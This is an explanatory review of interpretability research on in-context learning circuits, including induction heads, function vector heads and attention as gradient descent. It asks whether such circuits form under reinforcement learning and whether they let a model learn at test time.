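# Do in-context learning circuits arise under reinforcement learning, and do they enable learning at test time?

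## The question and the terms it uses

In-context learning is a trained neural network's ability to get better at a task by using something in its input, with no change to its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). For example, a chatbot given three sentences in a house style can write a fourth in that style. Interpretability researchers, who study the internals of such networks, have traced part of this ability to attention circuits such as induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. The networks in those studies learned by predicting text. Developers now also train language models on reward, and researchers have long trained game-playing and navigating agents on reward alone. It is much less settled whether reward produces similar circuits, and whether those circuits let a system learn anything substantial once training has stopped.

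### How a transformer computes

The transformer is the architecture behind most current language models. It turns each token of the input (a word or piece of a word) into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. It uses the last layer's vector at the final position to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Software picks one of these tokens, appends it to the input, and runs the transformer again to get the next one.

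Each layer contains an attention module and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that transforms each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h$ is the running set of vectors, the "residual stream", and $h'_\ell$ is that stream after attention has added its part. The plus signs matter. Every component adds its output to a shared sum, so a researcher can pick out one component's contribution and remove it.

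Only attention moves information between positions, so any use of earlier text has to pass through it. An attention module consists of several heads working in parallel. Each head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices to get a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The match between the query at position $t$ and the key at an earlier position $s$ sets how much of the value at $s$ the head brings forward:

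$$A_{t,s} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad \text{output}_t = W_O \sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}\, v_s$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the query vector and $W_O$ is a fourth learned matrix. The attention weights $A_{t,s}$ add up to one, so the head outputs a weighted average of earlier values. In "Ada picked up the violin. Later she put down the", a head at the final "the" might place most of its weight on "violin" and so raise that word's probability.

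In a language model, a position never reads from later positions. Its keys and values therefore stay the same as the text grows, so the software computes them once and stores them in the KV cache. The cache grows with every token, and later tokens get everything they use from earlier ones through it. The text and the weights fully determine its contents, so if the cache is deleted, the model can rebuild it by reading the text again.

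### Two training objectives

Pretraining on text minimises the next-token loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D} \sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $D$ for the corpus and $x_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. The model gets credit at every position for the probability it put on the token the writer actually used, whether or not the writer was right.

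Reinforcement learning (RL) maximises expected reward:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\,[R(\tau)]$$

The trajectory $\tau$ is a whole course of action, such as a game or a worked answer to a maths problem. The model produces it by sampling from its own policy $\pi_\theta$, the probabilities it gives to possible actions, and $R$ scores the result. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the score comes from a program that checks whether the answer is right. The simplest way to climb this objective follows the gradient

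$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[R(\tau) \sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid \tau_{<t})\Big]$$

where $a_t$ is the action at step $t$ and $\tau_{<t}$ is what came before it. The log-probability is the same quantity as in the next-token loss. But the model's own output has replaced the corpus, and the reward multiplies each sample. So RL can only reinforce behaviour that the model already produces now and then, and one number may have to serve as the feedback on thousands of tokens. The two objectives can also pull apart on content. If a corpus is full of people claiming that 0.999… is less than 1, prediction rewards the model for expecting that claim, and a checker that pays for correct mathematics penalises it.

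Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, argue that in-context learning follows predictably from the next-token prediction objective whenever the data come from what they call non-ergodic sources. Roughly, this means that the corpus mixes many kinds of document, and each document stays the same kind throughout. After a page of Portuguese legal prose, a good predictor has ruled out almost every other kind of document, so its loss is lower than it was on the first line. Their theory covers contexts like those in training, and they checked it on synthetic data, where they also reproduced the abrupt formation of induction heads.

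Reward exerts no such general pressure. A chess program that sees the whole board needs little memory of earlier moves, while an agent in a maze that changes every episode earns more reward if it remembers where it has been. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) covers both kinds of training with one definition, based on predictions or actions that depend on earlier observations. It proposes that any distribution of sequences in which later steps require earlier context will produce some kind of in-context learning. On that view, RL should produce the ability when the tasks require it. The proposal does not specify the mechanism, which could be an induction head or something very different.

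### Two senses of in-context learning

The phrase "in-context learning" has two established uses, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) distinguish in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. In one, it means that a model's loss falls at later positions in a text. They measure this as the average loss at the 500th token minus the average loss at the 50th, so a more negative score means more in-context learning. They acknowledge that these positions are somewhat arbitrary but report that other choices do not change their conclusions.

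In the other use, it means picking up a task from examples, often under the name "few-shot learning". *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) defines the set-up formally. A task is a mapping $g$ from inputs to outputs, and the prompt is a list of worked pairs followed by a new input:

$$p_n = \big((x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n), x_{n+1}\big), \qquad y_i = g(x_i)$$

The model succeeds if its most probable next token is $g(x_{n+1})$.

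Two examples show how much the two measures can differ. Suppose an insurance contract names "Thistlewood Maritime Holdings" in its first line and forty times after that. From the second mention on, the model can predict most of the name from its first few letters, so loss falls even though the model has learned no task. In the prompt "hot → cold, tall → short, early →", the right answer, "late", does not appear, so a model that could only copy would fail. But the prompt is only a dozen or so tokens long, so a score that compares loss at token 500 with loss at token 50 cannot measure this ability. Olsson and colleagues note that the two measures correlate on average, but that the loss-based one fails to isolate specific behaviours.

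An agent trained only on reward has no next-token loss, so in-context learning has to mean something closer to the few-shot sense of the term. The agent earns more reward as its record of past actions and their results gets longer, while its weights stay fixed. Researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning.

### Circuits, ablation and patching

Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of a model's computation. Its nodes are components such as attention heads and MLPs, or the features they represent, and its edges are the flows of information between them. A proposed circuit is a hypothesis about which parts produce a behaviour, and researchers test it by interfering with those parts.

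Ablation is the blunt way to interfere. The experimenter overwrites a component's output with zeros, or with its average over a dataset, and looks for damage to the behaviour. The test can also run in reverse, with the experimenter overwriting everything except the circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) writes this as

$$F(x) = M(x \mid do(a = \tilde{a})), \quad a \notin C$$

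where $M$ is the model, $C$ the circuit, $a$ an activation outside it and $\tilde{a}$ the replacement. If the behaviour survives, the circuit was enough to produce it. The same paper argues that the verdict depends heavily on how the experimenter ablates, including whether the replacement applies to whole components or only to the connections between them.

Activation patching is more selective than ablation because it replaces a component's output with one from a run of the same model on a different prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with landmarks. In their example, the model first runs on "The Louvre is in", and its activations are saved. It then runs on "The Colosseum is in", with one component's output overwritten by the saved version. If the probability shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information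 about which landmark the prompt names. Both prompts are English statements about a location, so the patch preserves that shared information, whereas ablation would remove it too.

What a patch shows depends on its direction. The clean prompt elicits the behaviour and the corrupted prompt does not. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the activation it replaces is necessary. Neither result implies the other. For example, if either of two heads can produce the behaviour alone, corrupting just one changes nothing, so both look dispensable. Real models do contain such backups. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding that backup components compensated for about 70% of a lost head's effect, in which case an ablation would show less than a third of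 what the head contributes. A small effect is thus weak evidence that a head plays no part in the behaviour.

Methods for finding circuits have two further limits that matter for studying learning at test time. First, most of them explain how a model chose one particular token, and Barez and colleagues say that behaviour spread over many generated tokens remains hard to analyse. An agent's improvement over fifty attempts is spread over many tokens. Second, ablation and patching show what a component does in the finished model, but not which training signal produced it. Finding that out requires comparing different models, or snapshots of one model before and after a stage of training.

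### Where a system can keep experience

After training, a system can store new experience in its activations, in written text or in its weights. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026) sort systems along these lines in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*. The main practical difference is how long the stored experience lasts.

Activations have the shortest-lived influence. The KV cache holds what the model has computed about the current session, and its influence ends with the session. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) uses $\theta_n$ for the weights and $s_n$ for the rest of the system's state after $n$ steps. In-context learning changes the state from $s_n$ to $s_{n+1}$ but leaves the weights the same, so $\theta_{n+1} = \theta_n$.

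An agent can carry information from one session to the next by saving notes, past solutions or instructions to a file and loading them later. *Learning on the Job* (2026) pairs a model whose weights never change with an external memory, and tests the system on the banking tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark for AI agents. The memory starts empty and stays active across four trials of each task. The benchmark normally wipes everything between trials, which prevents learning from one trial to the next. In one condition the system also receives the verified resolution after each failed episode. The accumulated memory transferred to other models, so at least part of what the system had gained was in the notes. Notes affect a model only when they re-enter its context as tokens, and a context can hold only a limited number of them.

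Changes to weights last longest and are the hardest to inspect. Test-time training updates the weights on the problem being solved. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that an operator can delete a harmful document from an external memory, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights.

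Some designs don't fit neatly into these categories. The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes Titans, a Google Research architecture with a memory module that updates its own parameters by small gradient steps as it reads. Those parameters are weights, but if each session starts with a fresh copy, they last no longer than activations do. In context distillation, which *What are the real problems of continual learning?* lists among the promising methods, developers move a document's contents from the context into the weights by training the model to make the same predictions without the document as it made with it.

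### Outer and inner loops

The outer loop is the training process that changes the network's weights. The inner loop is any learning the trained network then does in its activations, using a rule that the outer loop shaped.

Meta-reinforcement learning is RL over many tasks, with memory kept within each task, so that adapting quickly earns reward. Suppose a machine has two levers, one of which pays a coin 80% of the time and the other 20%. Each episode lasts 20 pulls, and the better lever is chosen at random at the start of each episode. A network that always pulls the same lever averages 10 coins per episode, while one that always pulled the better lever would average 16. If the network's input includes its earlier pulls and payouts, the outer loop will favour weights that make it try both levers and then stay with the one that pays more, because those weights earn more than 10 coins. When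 the weights are then frozen, the network still begins each new episode without information about which lever is better, and it still finds that lever without any change to its weights.

The outer loop can also train a model on prediction. A model trained on many documents, each with its own regularities, lowers its loss by working out the regularities of the document it is currently reading. Knowing the outer loop does not reveal the inner one. The lever network might keep running counts of payouts or follow a cruder rule, such as switching after two failures in a row, and total reward alone may not distinguish them. Circuit analysis tries to determine which method the network uses by examining its internal computation.

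### Three questions in one

With these terms, the question of whether in-context learning circuits arise under RL and enable learning at test time can be divided into three questions that need different evidence.

Does RL from scratch build in-context learning circuits in agents that never trained on text? Good evidence would be an agent that adapts within an episode and loses that ability when an experimenter ablates specific attention heads.

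Does RL on a pretrained language model build new circuits or change existing ones? Pretraining will usually have produced induction heads before RL begins, so finding them afterwards doesn't show that RL created them. Identifying what RL changed requires comparing the model with its base model, which is the same model after pretraining and before any further training.

A circuit diagram cannot show whether either kind of training yields learning that reaches new solutions, because that is a question about behaviour. A model may contain textbook induction heads but use them only to repeat what is already in its context. It may also improve over many attempts by settling on an answer it could have given at the start. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has argued that fixed weights tightly limit a model's ability to learn new solutions.

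That last question matters directly to safety testers. A common routine is to train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and then deploy it, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative treats the evaluation as valid for as long as the weights stay frozen. Pacchiardi and colleagues say that a deployed system can also change through its context and external memory. If they are right, and if those changes include abilities the model lacked when it was tested, the evaluation can miss those abilities even though the weights stay the same.

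## How in-context learning circuits work in text-trained models

Researchers understand in-context learning circuits best in language models trained on text, so any claim that reinforcement learning produces a similar circuit is a comparison with those. The best understood is the induction circuit, which copies the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Other attention heads carry a summary of the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. Some small transformers trained on regression problems appear to use attention to fit a line.

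### The induction circuit step by step

Suppose a model reads "Zorn Bek hired a boat. The next day Zorn", where each word is one token. The names are made up, and nothing in the training text gives a reason to expect "Bek" after "Zorn". A model with an induction circuit still gives "Bek" a high probability, using two attention heads in different layers.

The head in the earlier layer is a previous-token head. At every position, it attends to the position just before and copies information about the token there. When the model processes "Bek", the head therefore adds a signal to the residual stream that amounts to "preceded by Zorn", even though the signal has no use yet.

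The induction head is in a later layer. At the second "Zorn", its query matches keys that carry "preceded by Zorn", and only the key at "Bek" does. The head puts most of its attention there and raises the logit (the raw score that the model converts into a probability) of "Bek". With A for "Zorn" and B for "Bek", the rule is that after A B … A, the next token is probably B.

Separate matrices handle the matching and the copying. Let $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ be the matrices that produce queries, keys and values. Leaving out the scaling, the match between the current position $t$ and an earlier position $s$, and the vector that the head can copy from $s$, are

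$$\text{match}_{t,s} = h_t^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, h_s, \qquad \text{copy}_s = W_O W_V\, h_s$$

Interpretability researchers call $W_Q^\top W_K$ the query-key (QK) circuit, which determines where the head attends, and $W_O W_V$ the output-value (OV) circuit, which determines what it writes. In an induction head, the QK circuit compares the current token with the token before position $s$, and the OV circuit copies the token at $s$. The token at $s$ hardly affects the match, so the rule works even for pairs of tokens that never occurred together in training.

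The key at "Bek" depends on what another head wrote there, so the circuit needs at least two layers. Olsson and colleagues found no induction heads in their ordinary one-layer models. They also report evidence that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, performs induction with a different circuit. In GPT-2, the earlier head acts at the second "Zorn" rather than at "Bek". It attends back to the first "Zorn" and copies that token's position number. The induction head then shifts the number forward by one and attends to "Bek".

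### How researchers identify an induction head

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head as an attention head that, on a repeated sequence of random tokens, attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching) and raises that token's logit (copying). Because the tokens are random, the head can't be relying on familiar phrases.

The prefix-matching score measures the attention half of this definition. Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, computes a version of it from 32 random tokens followed by the same 32 again:

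$$s_{\text{ind}} = \frac{1}{32}\sum_{i=33}^{64} A_{i,\,i-31}$$

Position 40, for instance, repeats the token at position 8, so an ideal induction head at position 40 attends to position 9, which is 31 places back. A head that always put all its attention 31 places back would score 1. The score for previous-token heads is the average attention from each position to the one before it, $A_{i,\,i-1}$.

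The prefix-matching score does not measure what a head's OV circuit does. In models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that match prefixes well but lower the logit of the token they attend to. Anyone who looked only at attention patterns would mistake these for induction heads.

### The case that induction heads explain in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers, ranging from one-layer models with attention only to a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters. They gave six arguments that induction heads are behind most in-context learning, by which they meant the fall in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. They also rated how well each argument supports the claim. These are their ratings for the strong version, on which induction heads supply the *majority* of in-context learning:

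| Argument | Small attention-only models | Large models |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and in-context learning appear at the same time in training | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| An architecture that makes induction heads easier to form shifts in-context learning to match | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Removing induction heads removes in-context learning | Strong, causal | No rating |
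| Heads that copy random text also do more abstract things | No rating | Plausibility |
| The weights reveal how the circuit works, and the mechanism could extend to abstract patterns | Weak, mechanistic | No rating |
| Small and large models look alike on all these measurements | No rating | Analogy |

The ablations are the strongest evidence. When Olsson and colleagues removed induction heads from small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning disappeared. This result is easy to interpret because in-context learning in these models has to be roughly the sum of what the heads contribute. Removing induction heads from small models with MLPs also reduced in-context learning, but heads and MLPs interact in these models, so the size of the reduction no longer measures how much a head contributes. In one six-layer model with MLPs, removing a lone induction head even moved the in-context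 learning score in the opposite direction.

The architectural experiment is clever and also causal. Ordinary one-layer models can't build an induction circuit because no earlier head is available to write "preceded by Zorn". Olsson and colleagues therefore let each head blend the key at a position with the key at the position before:

$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

where training sets $\alpha$ and $\sigma(\alpha)$ lies between 0 and 1. The key at "Bek" can now contain "Zorn" without any help from another layer. One-layer models with this change did develop substantial in-context learning. That makes induction the minimal mechanism for a large gain, although a bigger model could well have others.

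The evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning is much weaker for large models. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models, only the observation that induction heads and most of the in-context learning appear in the same short stretch of training. They acknowledge that this stretch may be when a model first becomes able to chain heads across layers. That ability would make many other circuits possible along with induction, and those circuits might account for much of the in-context learning.

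Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in the 13-billion-parameter model that do more than copy. One head scores 0.85 on prefix matching, and when a sentence is given in English, French and German, it attends to the word in an earlier language that corresponds to the next word. Another head handled made-up lines such as "July bird: 0" and "blue pear: 3", where the number encodes whether the line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. At the colon, the head placed about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right category, compared with about 25% expected by chance. They describe such behaviour as a fuzzy version of the rule, in which A\* B\* … A leads to B when A\* resembles A and B\* resembles B. These examples show that induction heads can take part in something like few-shot learning, but a few hand-picked heads are not enough to establish how much of a large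 model's few-shot learning works this way.

### Function vector heads

To complete "hot → cold, tall → short, early →", a model has to work out the task from the examples and apply it to a new word, so copying is not enough. In October 2023, two groups reported that a single vector can carry the task.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found the heads responsible by activation patching. They first ran a model on many prompts for one task $t$, such as antonyms, and averaged each head's output at the last token to get $\bar{a}^t$. Then they shuffled the answers within the prompts, so that the examples no longer showed a consistent task, and ran the model again with one head's output overwritten by its average from the intact prompts. The head's score is the rise in the probability of the correct answer $y$:

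$$\text{effect}(a) = P(y \mid \tilde{p},\; a := \bar{a}^t) - P(y \mid \tilde{p})$$

where $\tilde{p}$ is the shuffled prompt. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model with 448 attention heads, they took the ten heads with the largest average effect over all tasks, and summed those heads' outputs to get the function vector

$$v_t = \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}^t$$

with $\mathcal{A}$ for the set of ten.

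Todd and colleagues then added this vector to the residual stream while the model read a query with no examples. Averaged over six tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and French translation, accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5% for GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. They counted only queries that the model gets right with ten examples, so these figures measure how much of the few-shot ability the vector restores. The choice of heads mattered a lot, since adding the average of the whole residual stream at one layer raised GPT-J's accuracy only to 9.5%. The vector also worked in ordinary prose. After the words 'The word "x", means', GPT-J produced an antonym 1.5% of the time without the antonym vector and 55.2% of the time with it.

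Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, describe the same phenomenon as compression. The model compresses the set of examples $S$ into one vector $\theta(S)$, and its answer to a new query $x$ then depends only on $x$ and $\theta(S)$. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that such a vector is a linear combination of the examples that works like one representative example.

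How the model forms the vector is less clear. Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, traced the flow of information in Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model, on five few-shot tasks. In the lower layers, the model builds a representation of each example that includes information from the preceding examples. Higher layers then combine these representations into information about the task.

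Todd and colleagues stress that a function vector triggers a procedure the model already has, rather than carrying out the task itself. Part of their evidence is that adding the vector in late layers has very little effect, presumably because too few layers remain to run the procedure. GPT-J learned antonyms and capital cities in pretraining, and the examples in the prompt determine which of these abilities it uses. Olsson and colleagues had already noted in a footnote that it is controversial to say in-context learning teaches a new ability as opposed to "locating" one. Function vectors are good evidence that some in-context learning locates existing abilities, but they don't show whether all of it does.

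Scoring heads by patching takes a separate run for every head and a set of shuffled prompts for contrast. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) instead proposes measuring how far a head's output on a task deviates from its predicted average behaviour, which takes one forward pass per prompt and no shuffled prompts. The selection was fairly stable, with seven to ten of the top ten heads recurring across different splits of the prompts. Needing fewer runs would make it easier to follow these heads through many snapshots of a training run.

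### Which heads few-shot learning depends on

Separate papers had presented induction heads and function vector heads as a main mechanism of in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two in twelve models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave every head an induction score and a function vector score, and used the top 2% on each score to represent that type, or about 20 heads of each type in a model with 1,024 heads.

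Induction heads and function vector heads hardly overlap. Seven of the twelve models had no head in both groups, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%. But the two scores are correlated. In most models the function vector heads are at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the induction heads rank similarly high on the function vector score. This is a serious problem for ablation studies, because removing the strongest induction heads also removes some heads with fairly high function vector scores, and the experimenter can't tell which loss hurt performance.

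Yin and Steinhardt's remedy was ablation "with exclusion". When they removed induction heads, they kept any head in the top 2% by function vector score, and vice versa. They removed 1% to 20% of a model's heads, replacing each removed head's output with its average over the task data. They chose function vector heads using scores on 26 tasks and measured accuracy on 19 others, with 100 prompts per task and ten examples per prompt.

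Without exclusion, removing induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did, and removing function vector heads hurt it even more. With exclusion, removing induction heads from models above one billion parameters hurt accuracy only about as much as removing random heads did. Removing function vector heads still hurt accuracy substantially, and the gap between the effects of removing the two kinds of head widened with model size. The two kinds mattered about equally only in the smallest model, which has 70 million parameters. Yin and Steinhardt report that the findings also hold when they replace the heads' outputs with zeros or with another head's output.

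Yin and Steinhardt also tested the ablations using the loss-based measure from 2022, and the ranking reversed. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected the difference in loss between early and late tokens more than removing function vector heads did, though less clearly so in the largest models. The results of Olsson and colleagues and of Yin and Steinhardt therefore conflict less than their main claims suggest, because each paper used a different one of the two meanings of in-context learning.

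Other ablations suggest that induction heads contribute more to few-shot learning. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (Sabry and Belz, 2025) cites an experiment by Crosbie and Shutova in which removing a small fraction of induction heads cut the benefit of examples by up to about 32% on abstract pattern tasks. In Sabry and Belz's own one-billion-parameter model, removing the top 2% of induction heads in each layer lowered the score on Todd and colleagues' tasks by 19.5%, compared with 4.0% for random heads. But a comparison with random heads can't separate the effect of copying from that of any task information the same heads carry, which is the confound that exclusion is meant to address.

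However, this design counts a head that both copies random text and carries task information as a function vector head, so the experiment never tests whether its copying contributes. Backup heads could also compensate for the loss of the copying heads. The safest conclusion is that larger models can do most few-shot tasks without their pure copying heads. Induction may still help some function vector heads form, since Yin and Steinhardt found that many of them start out as induction heads early in training.

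### A case where copying is enough

Induction seems to explain some in-context learning that looks sophisticated. In a 2025 experiment, Park and colleagues placed 16 common words on a four-by-four grid, without regard to their meanings. They had a language model read a random walk over the grid, a sequence such as "apple bird milk sand sun plane opera" in which each word is a neighbour of the one before. As the walk continued, the model assigned more probability to words that were valid next steps. Its internal representations of the words also changed. When averaged over many occurrences and projected onto two dimensions, they formed the grid. Park and colleagues concluded that the model reorganises its representations to solve the task.

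Arditi reproduced this in Llama-3.1-8B and proposed a much simpler explanation. Any word that followed "apple" earlier in the walk is a neighbour of "apple", so a model that copies earlier successors will always name a valid step. If so, removing the heads of the induction circuit should ruin performance. Intact, the model puts about 0.90 of its probability on valid next words after roughly a thousand tokens. Arditi set the outputs of selected heads to zero, out of 1,024 in total:

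| Heads removed | Probability on valid next words |
|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 0.60 |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 |

A model that knew only which 16 words could appear, and spread its guesses evenly over them, would score about 0.20. Removing the previous-token heads lowered the model's score most of the way to that level. With its top induction heads removed, the model did worse but still improved as the walk got longer, whereas removing its top previous-token heads stopped the improvement altogether. This fits the circuit described above, since every induction head that uses the "preceded by" signal depends on previous-token heads.

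The grid in the representations has an equally plain explanation. A previous-token head mixes some of the preceding word into each word's representation, and in this task the preceding word is always a neighbour. Arditi tested the idea with 16 random vectors $e_i$ and no language model at all. Adding to each vector the average of its neighbours $N(i)$,

$$\tilde{e}_i = e_i + \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j \in N(i)} e_j$$

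was enough to make the grid appear. In Llama, removing the previous-token heads disrupted the grid, while removing the induction heads left it intact even as performance collapsed. So the map can be there without the model being able to use it to predict the next step, and it is probably a by-product.

Arditi acknowledges that a real attention head transforms what it copies rather than simply adding it, and that the mixing account doesn't explain why the grid becomes clear only late in the walk. The result also covers only one task, which copying can solve. It is consistent with Yin and Steinhardt's result, because their tasks mostly require a mapping that copying can't supply. In studies of RL agents, then, an agent's internal map of a maze isn't evidence that the agent plans with it.

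### Attention as gradient descent

*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald and colleagues, 2023) and *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* (Akyürek and colleagues, 2023) showed that attention layers can also fit a new function to data, at least for linear regression. This differs from copying, which retrieves something from the context, and from function vectors, which retrieve something from the weights.

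Suppose the prompt contains two points on a line through the origin, (1, 2) and (2, 4), and asks for $y$ at $x = 3$. Ordinary gradient descent would fit a slope $w$ by reducing the squared error

$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i (w x_i - y_i)^2$$

At $w = 0$, the gradient is $-(1 \cdot 2 + 2 \cdot 4) = -10$. With a step size $\eta$ of 0.1, the slope becomes 1, and the prediction for $x = 3$ rises from 0 to 3. This is closer to the right answer, 6, but more steps are needed.

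The prediction after that first step can also be written without $w$:

$$\hat{y} = \eta \sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_{\text{query}}) = 0.1\,(2 \cdot 3 + 4 \cdot 6) = 3$$

This has the form of an attention head. The query is $x_{\text{query}}$, the key at each example is $x_i$, the value is $\eta y_i$, and the head sums the values in proportion to how well each key matches the query. It differs from a standard head only in omitting the softmax, which turns the matches into weights that sum to one. The layer produces the same prediction as a gradient step would, without changing any of the network's weights.

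Each additional layer can take another step. If the first layer also subtracts the current prediction for each example from that example's $y$, the remaining errors are 1 and 2. A second layer of the same kind then adds $0.1\,(1 \cdot 3 + 2 \cdot 6) = 1.5$, which raises the prediction to 4.5. A third layer brings it to 5.25, and further layers approach 6. The same layers would work for a line of any slope, including slopes not seen in training.

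Von Oswald and colleagues also trained small transformers with this simplified attention on regression problems, and the trained models closely matched the construction. Akyürek and colleagues found that trained transformers' predictions matched gradient descent or an exact regression formula, depending on the network's depth and the noise in the data. There is therefore good evidence that small networks trained only on regression problems run an inner loop that fits the examples in their context.

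This may not describe a language model at all, since a language model keeps the softmax and trains on text. The construction also puts each example's $x$ and $y$ at one position, whereas a prompt has them as separate tokens. A head that copies from the previous token might bring them together, and von Oswald and colleagues draw the parallel with induction heads. A harder problem is that positions in a language model can't read from later ones. In the calculation above, computing the first example's remaining error requires a slope fitted to both examples, but the first example's position can't read from the second. The construction's later steps therefore can't run as written.

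The order of the examples is another problem for the gradient descent account. Gradient descent on the summed error gives the same result whatever order the examples come in, but Bakalova and colleagues found that in Gemma-2 2B, each example's representation draws on the examples before it. This finding rules out gradient descent on the summed error but not every kind of gradient descent, since an algorithm that processes examples one by one could fit it. Olsson and colleagues saw no sign of a learned optimisation algorithm in their models.

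Researchers could show convincingly that a language model performs gradient descent in context by finding where it stores the remaining errors, changing one, and checking that the prediction moves by the amount a gradient step implies. Matching predictions alone wouldn't show this, because many methods make the same predictions on easy regression problems.

### What would count as a similar circuit under reinforcement learning

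These studies suggest three standards for saying that an RL-trained model has "the same kind of circuit": the same attention pattern, the same causal role, or the same algorithm. A model can meet some of these standards and not others, and claims about RL-trained models often don't specify which standard is being used.

The attention pattern is the easiest to check. The test with repeated random tokens works unchanged on a language model after RL, and for a game-playing agent, an experimenter could repeat a random stretch of observations and actions. But finding the pattern is weak evidence that the model depends on it. Sabry and Belz mixed artificial copying exercises into the pretraining text of some models, mostly random 20-token spans, each repeated forwards or backwards. The 0.5-billion-parameter models trained this way developed slightly more induction heads, and in earlier layers.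 Yet removing the top induction heads lowered these models' scores on Todd and colleagues' tasks by 8.3–12.5%, compared with 14.6% for a model trained on natural text alone. The differences are modest, and the ablations are noisy (in the smallest baseline model, removing *random* heads raised the score by 17%). Still, the exercises made induction heads easier to find without making the models rely on them more, and training on reward could easily do the same.

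A stricter test is whether the circuit causes the learning. If the two-lever agent from the first section has an in-context learning circuit, removing it should leave the agent's first few pulls unchanged but stop it from settling on the better lever. Accuracy has to be plotted against experience, as Arditi did, because a drop in the average score can also mean that the agent has become worse at everything. The ablation also needs controls for random heads and for other kinds of heads whose scores correlate with those of the removed heads. Even a clean result wouldn't show how the agent learns, because induction heads and function vector heads do different things and can both be necessary for learning from a prompt.

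The algorithm is the hardest part to establish, and it is where the analogy between RL agents and text models is most likely to fail. In the history "left, coin, right, nothing, left", an induction head at the last "left" would match the earlier "left" and copy "coin". That is a sensible prediction of the payout, but another part of the network still has to compare the levers and pick one. A head that copied past *actions* would be worse, since it would repeat a losing pull as readily as a winning one. An experimenter can tell these apart by swapping the payouts between the levers in the history. If the agent's next choice reverses, the agent is using its record of rewards and not just repeating its own behaviour. Further edits could distinguish running counts from cruder rules, or from temporal-difference learning, a standard RL method that updates each estimate of future reward from the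 next one.

Different circuits can also implement the same algorithm. GPT-2's position-shifting heads and the most familiar circuit, which uses a previous-token head, both complete A B … A with B. An RL agent without a previous-token head could therefore still perform induction.

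## What makes the circuits form during training

Olsson and colleagues observed that a transformer's induction heads form within a short stretch of training. Later experiments on small transformers explain much of this, and show that a model can lose its in-context learning if training continues. These models were all trained on prediction, so the experiments don't directly show what training on a reward would do. But they identify what the circuits need from a training signal, and a short calculation gives some idea of how much of that a reward provides.

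### Why the change is sudden

The parts of an induction circuit are of little use separately. A previous-token head helps only if a later head uses its output, and finding the right earlier token helps only if the model then copies that token to its own output. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, tested whether this dependence explains the sudden change. They trained two-layer transformers on images from Omniglot, a dataset of handwritten characters. Each sequence contained two labelled characters and then a third to label, which always matched one of the first two. Labels changed at random between sequences, so the model could find the answer only in the context.

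The model had five possible labels to choose from. It first reached 50% accuracy by splitting its probability between the two labels in the context, and then stopped improving for a while. Accuracy then jumped to almost 100% as heads in the second layer began to attend to the correct label. The finished circuit also worked on characters the model had never seen.

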